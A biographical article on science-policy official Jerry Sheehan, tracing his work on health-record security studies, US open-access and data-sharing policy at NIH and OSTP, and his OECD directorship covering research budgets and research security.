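# Jerry Sheehan: a career in science policy, from MIT to Director for Science, Technology and Innovation at the OECD

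## Engineering, technology assessment and a first period at the OECD, to 2006

Jerry Sheehan is an American science-policy official who heads the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (the STI directorate) at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is a Paris-based body that compares the policies of its 38 member countries and sets standards, most of them non-binding. Sheehan has held the post since July 2023, according to *Jerry Sheehan*, a speaker's biography from MWC Barcelona, a mobile-industry congress. He trained as an engineer and spent most of his earlier career in Washington, working for bodies that advise the US government or are part of it. He first worked at the OECD from 2000 to 2006, as an economist.

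### How the OECD works

Member governments steer the OECD through committees of officials from national ministries. Each committee covers a field such as science policy, decides what work it wants done and approves the results, usually by consensus. Working parties under the committees take narrower subjects. Permanent staff, organised in directorates, do the analysis. They collect statistics, draft papers and bring them to the delegates. A director leads these staff but cannot alone decide what the member countries will endorse.

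The usual standard is a Recommendation, which member governments adopt together. It carries political weight, but no court enforces it. It has practical effect when governments write it into their own laws and programmes, or when another forum takes it up. Brookings' *Andrew W. Wyckoff*, a profile of Sheehan's predecessor as director, reports that several recommendations from Wyckoff's time later became the basis of agreements in the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies, though profiles of speakers and fellows tend to present their subjects favourably.

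Countries also review one another. Typically OECD staff and outside experts visit a country, interview its officials and draft an assessment, and delegates from other member countries then question its government about the draft. The country under review can ignore the advice, though it has to explain itself to the other members.

Besides holding staff posts at the OECD, Sheehan has chaired its Working Party on Innovation and Technology Policy, a group of national delegates, according to his official OECD biography.

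### MIT and the Office of Technology Assessment

Sheehan earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and a master's in technology and policy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He then worked for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that Congress created in 1972 to give its members technical advice independent of the executive branch.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) carried out studies at the request of congressional committees. Its staff assembled outside advisers for each study and usually set out several policy options without choosing among them. The OTA's *Information Security and Privacy* is a typical example. A Senate committee and a House subcommittee requested it, and the staff drew on an advisory panel, four workshops and people in government, universities and industry. It covered cryptography policy, the protection of unclassified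 government information, and the law on electronic commerce and privacy. The OTA closed in September 1995, after a new Republican majority in Congress cut off its funding.

Sheehan's seniority at the OTA is a little unclear. According to his OECD biography, he directed assessments of science and technology policy. The announcement of his next government job, by the National Library of Medicine (2006), says only that he held a position at the office. Neither source names a report he worked on. Wyckoff also worked at the OTA before joining the OECD, and managed a programme there on information technology and commerce.

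### Two studies for the National Research Council

By the mid-1990s Sheehan was on the staff of the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, whose members came from universities and from companies such as Microsoft and Intel. The board was part of the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US national academies of science and engineering, which are private, non-profit societies that advise the federal government.

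The board's studies follow a pattern close to the OTA's. A sponsor, often a federal agency, poses a question and pays for the work. The board appoints a committee of outside experts, which gathers evidence and agrees on recommendations, and separate reviewers criticise the draft. A study director leads the staff. In the second of Sheehan's two health studies, the committee thanked the staff for keeping it on track and for helping members put their ideas "into coherent prose". Sheehan organised these reports and very likely helped draft them, but the committees were responsible for the recommendations.

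The National Library of Medicine (NLM), part of the National Institutes of Health, requested both studies. The first began in October 1995. The library wanted the health sector to make more use of computer networks but thought privacy and security problems had to be settled first. Earlier reports, including one from the OTA in 1993, had described the dangers to computerised medical records without evaluating which protections worked. For the National Research Council's *For the Record* (1997), the committee had to assess the safeguards health organisations already used, identify others worth testing and outline further research.

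Paul Clayton of Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center chaired the 15-member committee. Small teams spent a day and a half at each of six organisations: a large urban hospital, two tightly integrated health systems, a looser network of providers, a state health system and a large insurer. They read each site's policies in advance and talked to executives, doctors, nurses, lawyers and records staff during the visit. The committee kept the sites' names secret so people would speak candidly. The full committee also met five times and heard from insurers, software vendors, security experts and privacy advocates.

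The committee chose the six sites for their reputation as leaders, so its evidence reflects good practice in the mid-1990s, and the average hospital was probably worse. None of the six reported an outside attack that exposed patients' records on a large scale, and most health organisations still saw their own staff as the main danger. Hospitals often let every physician open every patient's record in case of an emergency, and many organisations kept no log of who had looked at what. The committee attributed much of this to weak incentives. Penalties were few, and vendors told the committee they had little reason to build security features that customers did not ask for.

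Its first recommendation was a list of practices that any organisation holding patient records could adopt at once. Each user should have a personal log-on and see only the information their job requires. Systems should record every access to clinical information, and patients should be able to see the log for their own records. Organisations should encrypt patient data before sending it over the internet, run password-cracking programs against their own systems every month, appoint a security officer, train all users and punish violations whatever the offender's rank. The committee had seen each practice working somewhere, reportedly at reasonable cost, although it did not calculate costs itself.

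Beyond its recommendations for single organisations, the committee proposed a standing group on health security standards and a clearing house for reports of security incidents. It thought a dozen full-time employees might be enough to start the clearing house. It wanted the benefits of any universal patient number weighed against the risk to privacy, and warned that an unmodified Social Security number would do little or nothing to stop medical records being linked to other personal data. It also called for more research on security technology.

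The committee worried most about a problem outside its brief, which was that insurers, employers and drug-benefit managers could lawfully obtain large amounts of identifiable patient data, with few limits on what they did with it. The members felt they lacked the range of expertise to settle the issue and called for a national debate. *Tighten security on electronic data, panel tells information industry*, a trade-press article published by Relias Media at the time, treated this call as the most important part of the report.

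### *For the Record* and the federal security rule

When the NLM hired Sheehan in 2006, it described *For the Record* in its announcement as a "blueprint" for the security regulations under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The library was hardly neutral, since it had commissioned the report and Sheehan had directed the study for it. The history of the regulations supports a narrower claim.

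Before the report came out, Congress had passed HIPAA, which required the Department of Health and Human Services to adopt security standards and listed considerations such as cost, staff training and the value of audit trails. The National Research Council committee hoped that its list of practices might inform the standards. The department's official advisers on health data held two days of hearings in August 1997 and recommended a rule that did not depend on particular technologies.

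The draft rule followed a year later, in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Security and Electronic Signature Standards* (1998). The department listed those advisers and a series of standards and industry bodies as the groups it had consulted, but not the National Research Council. Much of the rule still overlaps with the committee's report, including training, sanctions, audits, individual log-ons and a person responsible for security. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because the committee had collected practices already in use, which the department could have found elsewhere. The two documents disagree on dial-back, in which a computer hangs up and calls the user's approved number. The committee had rejected it as inadequate protection for remote access, but the draft rule accepted telephone callback as one of five ways to verify a user's identity.

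The final rule, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Health Insurance Reform* (2003), is better evidence. The department had received about 2,350 comments on the draft, many complaining that 69 compulsory features were too burdensome. It responded by making many of the features "addressable", which meant that an organisation could adopt the measure, substitute another, or do without if it documented why and still met the general standard. Thirteen features stayed compulsory. The department said it chose them based on the expertise of federal security specialists and accepted industry practice, and on chapter 6 of *For the Record*, where the committee had set out its practices for immediate use. It also matched items one by one, for example tracing the duty to analyse and manage risks to the committee's advice on system assessment.

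The rule as a whole took its basic design from the statute, so "blueprint" is too strong a description. The word fairly describes one of the two acknowledged sources for the compulsory core. The rule also did not cover the lawful data sharing that had troubled the committee most, because the department dealt with permitted uses and disclosures in a separate privacy rule.

### *Networking Health*

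The second study, the National Research Council's *Networking Health* (2000), examined what the internet would have to do before the health sector could rely on it. Edward Shortliffe of Columbia University chaired the committee, which again had 15 members, drawn from medicine and networking. Two had served on the earlier committee, and six others from that committee reviewed the new draft. The committee met five times between September 1998 and June 1999, and again in September 1999 to address the reviewers' comments. This time it named the places it visited, including Stanford University, NASA's Ames Research Center, Kaiser Permanente in northern California and the Washington State Department of Health.

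The members sorted health uses of the internet into six areas and judged how much each depended on five properties of a network. Bandwidth is the amount of data a network can carry, and latency is the time a packet takes to cross it. Availability is the likelihood that the network is working, security covers the confidentiality and integrity of the data, and ubiquity is how widely people can get access. In the table below, 1 stands for minimal and 4 for great importance. The committee based the scores on judgement rather than measurements.

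| Area | Bandwidth | Latency | Availability | Security | Ubiquity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer health | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Clinical care | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Finance and administration | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Public health | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Professional education | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Biomedical research | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Clinical care was the hardest case because a video consultation needed about 384 kilobits per second in both directions, sometimes for half an hour. The internet of 2000 delivered data on a best-effort basis and could not guarantee that rate. Engineers had written standards for reserving capacity or buying a better grade of service, but no mechanism carried such a guarantee from one internet provider's network to the next, and the many small organisations in American health care would be using many different providers. Home broadband also had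 far less capacity for uploads than for downloads.

Besides technical problems, the National Research Council committee found that health organisations had little reliable information on costs and benefits, that state licensing rules hampered consultations across state lines, and that some remote consultations had no payment mechanism. It wanted service guarantees and stronger security tried out first on the test networks of the Next Generation Internet, a federal research programme. It asked the health department to fund pilot projects linking several organisations and asked large federal health agencies to act as early users. It also wanted the NLM to bring together doctors and network engineers, who had seldom dealt with each other.

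The NLM said in its 2006 announcement that the study had influenced the health department's policy on a nationwide health information network, but it cited no particular decision. The claim also lacks support comparable to the credit that *For the Record* received in the 2003 rule.

### Senior economist at the OECD, 2000 to 2006

In 2000 Sheehan moved to Paris as a principal administrator and senior economist at the OECD. He broadened his work from computing in medicine to the economics of innovation, and now wrote for officials of many governments.

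He co-ordinated the *Science, Technology and Industry Outlook*, which the OECD calls a flagship publication. The series normally appears every two years. It surveys trends in research and innovation across the member countries and compares their governments' responses, using national statistics that follow common OECD definitions and information that governments supply about their policies. The OECD later replaced "Industry" in the title with "Innovation", and the 2025 edition appeared while Sheehan was director.

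He analysed patent licensing, technology transfer, and companies' spending on research and development. In patent licensing, the owner of an invention lets someone else use it, usually for a fee. Technology transfer is the movement of inventions and know-how from one organisation to another, often from a university or public laboratory to a firm. In both cases, governments that pay for research have to consider who may use the results and on what terms.

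Shortly before he left Paris, Sheehan took part in European government discussions about public access to the results of government-funded research, according to the US National Library of Medicine. He joined the library on 5 September 2006 as its assistant director for policy development.

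## Open-science policy in the US government, 2006 to 2023

Sheehan joined the NLM, the world's largest biomedical library, in September 2006. The library also runs public databases, including PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text papers. He worked there for almost seventeen years, with two spells at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and co-ordinates the federal science agencies. His main subject throughout was open science, the effort to make papers, data and other research results free for anyone to read and reuse.

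| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| September 2006 to July 2017 | Assistant Director for Policy Development, NLM |
| September 2015 to January 2017 | Assistant Director for Scientific Data and Information, OSTP, on loan from the NLM |
| From 31 July 2017 | Deputy Director, NLM |
| Part of 2021 | Assistant Director for Scientific Integrity and Data Access, OSTP |
| 2022 to 2023 | Deputy Director for Policy and External Affairs, NLM |

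The dates of the first White House posting come from Knowledgespeak's *National Library of Medicine names Jerry Sheehan as new NLM Deputy Director* (2017), a trade-press summary of the library's announcement. The second posting is harder to date. Minutes from the National Library of Medicine (2021) show him speaking as its deputy director on 22 April 2021. A biography for SC21, a supercomputing conference held that November, gives his White House title. By 8 February 2022, the National Library of Medicine's *Minutes of the Board of Regents Meeting* (2022) list him as deputy director again. He was probably at the White House for part of the time between those two meetings, but the posting may have started earlier or ended later, because officials on loan often keep their old title.

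### Free access to NIH-funded papers

Scientists usually publish government-funded research in journals that readers or their libraries pay for. A public access policy requires them to make a free copy available as well. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the library's parent body, has had a compulsory policy since 2008, when Congress required one in that year's appropriations act.

When a journal accepts a paper by a scientist with an NIH grant, the scientist, or the publisher on the scientist's behalf, deposits the final peer-reviewed manuscript in PubMed Central. Under the 2008 rule, the archive could keep the paper closed for up to 12 months after publication, after which anyone could read it. This embargo protected journals because libraries whose users needed new papers at once had a reason to keep subscribing.

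In *Open Science Priorities and Next Steps* (2022), slides for a National Academies meeting, Sheehan counted 1.4 million NIH-supported articles added to the archive since 2008, with more than 100,000 arriving each year. Publishers supplied the final published article for 47 percent of them, and the rest were accepted manuscripts. A third had no embargo.

Sheehan had been at the library for just over a year when the act passed. A National Academies biography, written while he was assistant director, credits him with "leadership roles" in forming and carrying out the policy. The National Library of Medicine's *Jerry Sheehan, Deputy Director of Policy and External Affairs* (2023), a notice of his departure, says only that he "shepherded" the library's involvement. The second description seems safer, because Congress made the rule, NIH as a whole applied it, and the library ran the archive it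 depended on.

### The 2013 memorandum

Other federal agencies had no such law, so in February 2013 OSTP sent a memorandum to every department and agency that spent more than $100 million a year on research and development. Each had to write a plan for improving access to the papers and digital data from the research it funded. After OSTP reviewed the plan, the agency had to choose an archive and apply the new requirements to its own scientists and those it funded. The limit for making papers public was again 12 months after publication.

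Data needed a different approach, because a dataset may contain patients' details or be very expensive to store. Agencies usually required a data management plan, in which researchers describe at the outset what data they will collect and how they will preserve and share them. Agencies could weigh privacy, national security and the cost of preservation before deciding what to release.

Sheehan co-chaired the Interagency Working Group on Digital Data in 2011 and 2012. According to the National Academies biography, the group's work informed the memorandum, but the biography does not identify any provision that came from the group.

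Sheehan took on a larger role in September 2015, when the library lent him to OSTP to lead the effort to get agencies to finish their plans and start applying them. He also handled policy on scientific collections and medical imaging, according to SC21. He published two progress reports, *Federally Funded Research Results Are Becoming More Open and Accessible* (Sheehan, 2016) for Open Access Week in October 2016, and *Making Federal Research Results Available to All* (Sheehan, 2017) eleven days before the Obama administration ended. The figures below come from these reports.

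| Measure | October 2016 | January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies with public access plans | 19 | 22 |
| Their share of federal R&D spending | over 98% | over 99% |
| Agencies requiring free access to papers from all newly funded research | 16 | 17 |
| Agencies requiring data management plans for new research | 13 | 14 |

By January 2017, almost four years after OSTP asked for plans, every agency the memorandum covered had one. Three more agencies had begun to phase in the rule on papers, and four more had begun to phase in the rule on data.

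These figures count plans and requirements and don't show how many researchers complied. The spending figure can also mislead, because it includes an agency's whole research budget from the day its plan is in place. In his January post, Sheehan put the number of free papers across all the agencies' systems at more than 4.2 million, but most of them would have been there without the 2013 memorandum. PubMed Central alone had passed 4 million by October, and the other collections he listed then, at the departments of Energy, Defense and Agriculture and the National Science Foundation, held roughly 160,000 between them. PubMed Central also holds a great deal besides federally funded work, and even in 2022 only 1.4 million of its articles fell under the NIH count.

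Work on research data was at an even earlier stage. The Department of Veterans Affairs had received 1,677 data management plans since it began requiring them in January 2016, and the Department of Education had received 63 over two fiscal years. The Department of Transportation had released more than 800 datasets.

Sheehan was the official in charge of the effort when the last plans came in, but it is hard to say how much he contributed. Neither post gives the number of plans already complete when he arrived, and he attributed the work to dozens of staff across the agencies. He also reported that an Interagency Working Group on Open Science was created in October 2016 to keep the agencies talking to each other after the plans were done. He later co-chaired the government's Subcommittee on Open Science, according to his OECD biography.

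### Delegate to the G7 and the OECD

Open science was by then on the agenda of several international bodies. Research teams often span countries, and if a rule binds only a team's American members, other funders decide how the rest of its data is shared. In May 2016 the G7's science ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and agreed to set up a working group on open science to identify good practices for opening up papers and data, and to look at how to reward scientists who share their work. Universities and funders mostly judge researchers by their publications, so someone who spends months preparing a dataset for others may get little credit for it.

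Sheehan was the US delegate to this group, though his OECD biography does not give the length of his term. The group planned its first meeting for November 2016, while he was at the White House.

Sheehan also kept up his connection with the OECD. He chaired its Working Party on Innovation and Technology Policy, apparently at some time between 2013 and 2015. His National Academies biography, which lists the role, mentions the 2013 memorandum but not his White House posting. His conference talk *Open Science* (February 2016) covered American progress and the OECD's role. In his progress report that October, he wrote that the OECD's science policy committee would put open science near the top of its agenda until 2018. He had therefore worked with the OECD as both a staff member and a delegate before he returned to run a directorate there.

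Around the same time, he was vice president of the International Council for Scientific and Technical Information and deputy chair of CENDI, a group of federal agencies that manage scientific information. CENDI compiled the central list of the agencies' public access plans.

### NIH rules on trials, genomes and data

Sheehan returned to the library in 2017 and became its deputy director on 31 July. He shared responsibility with the director, Patricia Flatley Brennan, for developing and evaluating programmes, forming policy and co-ordinating the library's activities. He also ran its daily operations and took charge in her absence. By then NIH's open-science policies covered much more than papers, and according to the National Academies biography, he had a leading role in several of its policies on data.

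A National Institutes of Health (NIH) policy that took effect in 2017 requires researchers to register NIH-funded clinical trials near the start and to report summary results afterwards, whether or not a journal publishes them. The registrations and results go into ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that the National Library of Medicine runs. Researchers and companies are more likely to publish a trial that succeeds than one that fails, so doctors who rely on journals can get too favourable a view of a treatment. Registration matters as much as reporting, because a public record of what a trial set out to measure makes it harder to change the question after the results are in.

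A large collection of genomes is far more useful when many laboratories can search it, but a genome can identify the person it came from. Under the Genomic Data Sharing Policy, in force since 2015, the NIH expects researchers to share large-scale genomic data and to obtain participants' consent for later use. Scientists must apply for access to data that could expose individuals and accept conditions on how they use the data.

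The broadest of these rules is the NIH Data Management and Sharing Policy, which replaced a 2003 policy and took effect on 25 January 2023. As Sheehan described it, the policy covers all NIH-supported research that generates scientific data. Applicants write a plan, which researchers must follow once NIH approves it. They must share the data behind a paper by the time it is published, and any other data by the end of the award. NIH issued extra guidance on choosing an archive, the costs a grant may cover, participants' privacy, and data from American Indian and Alaska Native communities.

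The policy asks researchers to share as much as they can within ethical, legal and technical limits. Officials sometimes described it more strongly. In their 2022 essay *Public Access to Advance Equity*, Nelson, Marcum and Isler of OSTP wrote that the policy required researchers to share all data from newly funded projects.

There is little documentation of what Sheehan personally contributed to these policies. His employers and conference organisers credit him with helping to form and apply them, and the National Library of Medicine again uses the word "shepherded" for its part in the genomic and data-sharing rules. None of them names a clause he drafted or a dispute he settled. The record of his committee work is a bit more specific. While he was assistant director, he managed an NIH-wide committee on biomedical informatics and chaired its group on common data elements, which are standard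 ways of asking a question and recording the answer so that results from different studies can be combined.

The library also tested free access to preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. Its pilot focused on NIH-funded work on COVID-19 and had added more than 3,600 preprints to PubMed Central by the end of 2022. Unreviewed papers could have damaged the archive's reputation, but survey results reported to the library's board in February 2022 showed no loss of trust in the information it provided.

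### Scientific integrity

In January 2021, a week after taking office, President Biden signed *Restoring Trust in Government Through Scientific Integrity and Evidence-Based Policymaking*, a memorandum on political interference in government science. He told the director of OSTP to ensure that agencies had policies against improper interference in research and against the suppression or distortion of findings. He also ordered a task force to review how well existing policies worked.

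The task force first met on 14 May 2021, with 46 members. Alondra Nelson of OSTP led it, and Sheehan was one of four co-chairs from other parts of the government, according to SpaceRef's *The White House Announces Scientific Integrity Task Force Formal Launch and Co-Chairs*, a copy of the official release. The other three came from the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Education and the US Geological Survey. Sheehan's second OSTP post also covered both open science and protection against undue interference.

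The task force published its report in January 2022. Katherine Klosek of the Association of Research Libraries summarised it for the association's members, and the Coalition for Networked Information reprinted her summary in its newsletter, *Update on Developments in Science Nationalism* (2022). The task force judged federal science "fundamentally sound" but warned that political interference could undermine decisions and public trust. It thought the danger was greater at regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency than at NIH or the National Science Foundation, which mostly pay for research done elsewhere. That makes sense, because a finding about a pollutant can lead directly to a rule that costs an industry money.

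The report treated open science as a safeguard. If an agency publishes its study plan in advance, and later the data and computer code, outsiders can check whether anyone changed the conclusions along the way. The task force recommended timely release of all three. It had asked the public for comments in June 2021, but all its members worked for the executive branch, so the government was largely reviewing itself. It offered agencies good practices to adapt and left for later a framework for judging each agency's policy.

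### The end of the embargo

By September 2022 Sheehan had become the library's Deputy Director for Policy and External Affairs, a post it had filled within the past year, according to minutes of that month's board meeting. Michael Huerta later became acting deputy director for operations and innovation, with equal rank, as the National Library of Medicine announced in *Michael Huerta, PhD, Named Acting Deputy Director for Operations and Innovation*. Sheehan's last post there was thus narrower than the one he had taken up in 2017, and closer to the work he had done since 2006.

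A month before that board meeting, OSTP had issued a new memorandum that ended the 12-month embargo. It called for the results of all federally funded research to be free to the public immediately on publication by 31 December 2025. Nelson, Marcum and Isler defended the change on grounds of fairness, arguing that wealthy universities can afford journal subscriptions while community colleges, small businesses and the general public often cannot. They do not mention Sheehan, who was back at the library when the memorandum appeared, and no source credits him with writing it.

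The Association of American Publishers complained that OSTP had not consulted publishers properly and that the economic effect would be serious. If every federally funded paper is free from the first day, libraries have less reason to subscribe, and journals may charge authors publication fees instead. OSTP replied that researchers could include reasonable publication costs in their grant budgets. That helps authors whose grants are still running, but it shifts the cost to taxpayers without reducing it. Sheehan's figure that a third of NIH papers were already available without an embargo shows that immediate access was workable for many journals. It is weaker evidence for journals that depend on subscriptions, because journals that charge authors probably published a good part of that third.

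Sheehan's documented role was preparing NIH to comply. In slides from December 2022, he set out plans for a revised public access policy by the end of 2025 and a policy on persistent identifiers by the end of 2027. These identifiers are permanent codes for papers, datasets and researchers, which let a funder trace a grant's results even after people change jobs or names. He promised that planning would come first, with chances for the public to comment. He left for the OECD in 2023, before NIH had finished.

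By January 2024, eleven agencies and bureaus had posted new or updated plans, including NIH, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Marks the Anniversary of OSTP’s Year of Open Science*. NIH's revised policy took effect under a new administration on 1 July 2025, six months earlier than the memorandum required. Papers accepted since that date must be free in PubMed Central as soon as the journal publishes them.

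## Director at the OECD from 2023: the post and the directorate's work

On 20 April 2023 the National Library of Medicine announced that the OECD had appointed Sheehan as its Director for Science, Technology and Innovation. He took up the post in July. He succeeded Andrew Wyckoff, whose undated page on the OECD's events site gives the same title.

Sheehan came from outside the OECD, having left its staff in 2006. His earlier post as deputy director was at the American library. One of the directorate's own deputy directors, the Danish economist Jens Lundsgaard, had held that rank since 1 October 2022, according to the OECD's *Jens Lundsgaard*. He had worked at the OECD from 2001 to 2011 and then in a senior post at Denmark's business ministry. Audrey Plonk, formerly of the chip maker Intel, ran the directorate's digital economy division from 2019 to 2023 and then became its other deputy director.

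Of the deputies, Lundsgaard helps oversee work on science, industry, productivity and the green transition, according to the OECD. Plonk is responsible for digital policy, including artificial intelligence, data governance and online safety, according to her profile on the OECD's AI website, *Audrey Plonk*.

Sheehan was still director on 5 February 2026, when he spoke at a seminar in Tokyo. *Audrey Plonk* (2026), a page from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists Plonk as deputy director in July 2026. The latest dated document that mentions Lundsgaard is from October 2025. These records do not show whether all three were still in post in December 2026.

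### What the director decides

Committees of member governments have the final say over the directorate's work, so its publications are poor evidence of Sheehan's personal views. The *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook 2025*, the latest in the series he had co-ordinated twenty years earlier, shows how responsibility is divided. In its acknowledgements, the OECD (2025) names the staff who wrote each chapter. Michael Keenan co-ordinated them under the guidance of Alessandra Colecchia, head of the Science and Technology Policy Division. Sheehan, Lundsgaard and Colecchia reviewed every chapter. National delegates discussed the work at committee sessions in November 2024 and April 2025, and the committee approved the text on 19 September 2025.

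A director can shape a report like this by commenting on drafts, but the acknowledgements do not record what Sheehan changed. Delegates also decide much smaller matters. When staff wanted to revise a survey of national policies in December 2022, the OECD sent delegates the proposed questions, gave them until 10 January to comment and left final approval to the committee (OECD, 2022).

### The six committees

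Around the time Sheehan arrived, the directorate served six committees, according to the OECD. One of them, on shipbuilding, is formally a working party of the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body.

| Committee | Main subjects | Work under way in mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Economy Policy | Internet access, privacy, digital security, AI | Global Forum on Technology, which first met in June 2023 |
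| Consumer Policy | Consumer protection across borders | Global Recalls Portal; a proposal for a first consumer ministerial in late 2024 |
| Industry, Innovation and Entrepreneurship | Productivity, industrial policy, small firms | Studies using data on individual firms |
| Scientific and Technological Policy | Research, innovation, emerging technologies | Preparation of a ministerial meeting for spring 2024 |
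| Steel | Market distortions | Support for a G20-mandated forum on excess steel capacity |
| Shipbuilding | Market distortions | Talks between governments, industry and trade unions |

Much of this was under way before Sheehan started. Ministers had announced the Global Forum on Technology in December 2022, and it held its first session a month before he took office. It has since covered immersive technologies, quantum technologies and synthetic biology. The industry committee supplied a chapter of the 2025 Outlook, in which staff argued that a government planning industrial policy should look beyond a sector to its suppliers, customers, investors and start-ups.

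Sheehan's background was closest to the work of the science and technology committee. Its subsidiary groups include the Working Party on Innovation and Technology Policy, which he had chaired, and the Global Science Forum, which deals with research policy. Others cover research statistics, biotechnology, space and the ocean economy.

### The April 2024 science ministerial

The science committee met at ministerial level in April 2024 for the first time in nine years, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Emerging Trends in Science, Technology, and Innovation Policies by the OECD* (2025). The theme was "transformative" policy for a sustainable and inclusive future. This means steering research and innovation towards large changes, such as a low-carbon economy, as well as funding more of both. The committee had chosen this direction before Sheehan arrived, and its project on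 the subject, "S&T Policy 2025", was already guiding the directorate's work in December 2022.

The meeting produced a formal text, OECD/LEGAL/0501, with four headings. In slides for a lecture in Tokyo, *Global co-operation and competition in science, technology and innovation*, Sheehan (2025) listed them as transformative policies, shared values in international co-operation and the governance of technology, a more inclusive science system, and better evidence for policy. Two longer documents accompanied the text.

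The first, the Agenda for Transformative Science, Technology and Innovation Policies, covers ten policy areas. For international work, it recommends that governments align their research priorities and co-ordinate funding for global problems. It also recommends strengthening open science and protecting the security of the research system, two aims that can easily conflict. The directorate planned a guide to each of the ten areas for 2025 and 2026, along with online toolkits, groups in which officials learn from each other, and a new method for reviewing whether a country's research system is ready for such policies.

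The other document was the Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies. Anticipatory governance means looking for a technology's risks while it is still possible to influence how people develop and use it. The OECD planned to apply the framework in stages, from general guidance to principles for a particular technology and then to practical toolkits. Neurotechnology, which covers devices that read or alter activity in the nervous system, had reached the toolkit stage by January 2025. According to Sheehan's slides, ministers "welcomed" the framework, which is a weaker commitment than adopting it as a standard.

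It is hard to tell how much governments have used any of this. After Sheehan's January 2025 lecture, the Japan Science and Technology Agency found much in common between the OECD's work and Japan's science plan for 2026 to 2030. But the agency was his host, Japan had only begun to draft the plan, and agreement on general aims does not show that the OECD changed it.

### Public research budgets in the 2025 Outlook

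The OECD released the Outlook on 28 October 2025. In the executive summary, the OECD (2025) reported that government allocations for research and development (R&D) across its member countries fell by 1.9 percent in 2024. Sheehan (2026), in *OECD STI Outlook 2025 Highlights*, told his Tokyo audience that budgets had "stagnated". The word is slightly milder than the figure, though a small fall in one year does not establish a trend.

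Over the past decade, public R&D spending on energy rose by 76 percent and defence R&D budgets by 75 percent, nearly twice as fast as R&D spending overall, according to an OECD press release (2025). Governments increasingly want dual-use research, which serves both civil and military purposes. The Outlook predicts that some countries will relabel part of their civil research as defence work to help meet military spending targets. If this happens, future defence figures will overstate how much the research itself has changed.

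The OECD mainly advises governments to make each programme serve several goals, so that money spent on competitiveness, for example, also helps to cut emissions. It also recommends closer co-ordination between ministries and using public funds to attract private finance. This advice is sensible when money is short, but the OECD acknowledges that the goals can conflict, in which case a government still has to choose between them.

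### Research security

Research security means protecting research from theft, foreign interference and attacks on academic freedom. This is hardest in basic science. Governments have long controlled exports of knowledge about nuclear or chemical weapons, but they have usually exempted basic research, whose uses nobody yet knows. That exemption is harder to defend in fields such as quantum computing and artificial intelligence, where early results may have both commercial and military value.

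China's Thousand Talents Programme, which ran from 2008 to 2023 and attracted an estimated 7,000 to 8,000 participants, alarmed OECD governments. The OECD Outlook chapter *Reconfiguring scientific co-operation in a changing geopolitical environment* (2025) describes how part-time participants often set up a laboratory in China that mirrored the one they ran in an OECD country. Knowledge could then move regularly between the two laboratories, and the scientists' obligations to their two employers could conflict.

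Governments have responded in different ways. Since 2024 Canada has refused grants in listed sensitive fields when a researcher on the application receives money or other support from a listed organisation with military or state security ties. German research bodies have declined to set such restrictions by country, institution or topic and prefer to judge each case. The US National Science Foundation also assesses risks project by project, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency has copied the approach in a pilot for quantum science and semiconductors. A list is easier to apply, and researchers can check in advance whether it affects them. Case-by-case review can spare harmless projects, but it takes time and expertise.

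The OECD counted 27 national policy initiatives on research security in 2018 and more than 250 in 2025. Forty-one countries had at least one in 2025, up from 12 in 2018.

### How the OECD counted the measures

The figures come from STIP Compass, a database the OECD runs with the European Commission. Government officials fill in a survey for it every two years, and the latest round ran from February to July 2025 (Tomoe, Howoldt and colleagues, 2025, *Overarching analysis of the 2025 EC-OECD STIP Survey data*). An initiative counts if it pursues a public goal in science, technology or innovation policy, aims to influence how people or organisations behave, and lasts longer than a single event. The staff guide officials and tidy up the answers, but governments write the descriptions themselves.

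A law that binds every university and a set of voluntary guidelines can therefore each count as one initiative. For this reason, Tomoe and colleagues caution against reading too much into totals. They also note that some countries report far more fully than others. Science|Business' *As the EU gets serious about protecting its research*, a news report on the figures, points out that research security policies sometimes overlap with policies on research integrity, the wider rules of honest scientific conduct.

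Changes in the survey may also have inflated the increase. The whole database grew by about 60 percent, from 5,470 initiatives in the 2019 survey to 8,700 in 2025, when officials could first use an AI tool to fill in part of the form. That growth explains only a small part of the ninefold rise. A change in the questions may matter more. The staff proposed a separate question on research security for the 2023 survey, and officials tend to report more about a subject when asked about it directly.

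The starting figure is also uncertain. The survey runs in odd-numbered years, so the count for 2018 probably relies on the dates officials gave for their initiatives. It could omit initiatives that ended before the survey added the new question.

Even so, the rise is too large to be explained by the survey alone, and many of the new measures are easy to identify. Besides Canada's funding rule, they include a Danish advisory centre set up inside the security service in 2023 and American guidelines issued in 2024 for university security programmes. The "almost ten times" figure suggests rapid growth in policymaking, but it does not measure how strict the rules are or how many researchers they affect.

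### Openness and security

International collaboration in science grew for decades and has recently levelled off. Papers with authors in more than one country rose from 22 percent of OECD countries' publications in 2013 to 27 percent in 2023, but the rates for the United States and the European Union have hardly changed since 2018. China's rate fell markedly between 2020 and 2023, mostly because its scientists published less with Americans.

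The OECD links the slowdown to geopolitical tension and tighter oversight, which is plausible but hard to prove from publication counts. Its staff note that China's research system has grown so much that Chinese scientists can find more leading partners at home. The pandemic also disrupted travel in the same years. Chinese scientists still collaborated more intensively with the United States in 2023 than with Japan, the United Kingdom or the European Union.

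Sheehan spent much of his American career persuading agencies to open up their research, and he now leads staff who advise governments on what to protect. He has publicly supported both aims. In his January 2025 lecture he said a key challenge was to reconcile strategic competition with joint action on problems such as climate change. In February 2026 he warned of "over-securitisation", meaning security rules so broad that they damage research quality, hold back innovation and fragment co-operation on global problems. He wanted governments to work with scientists and businesses to develop proportionate, precise rules.

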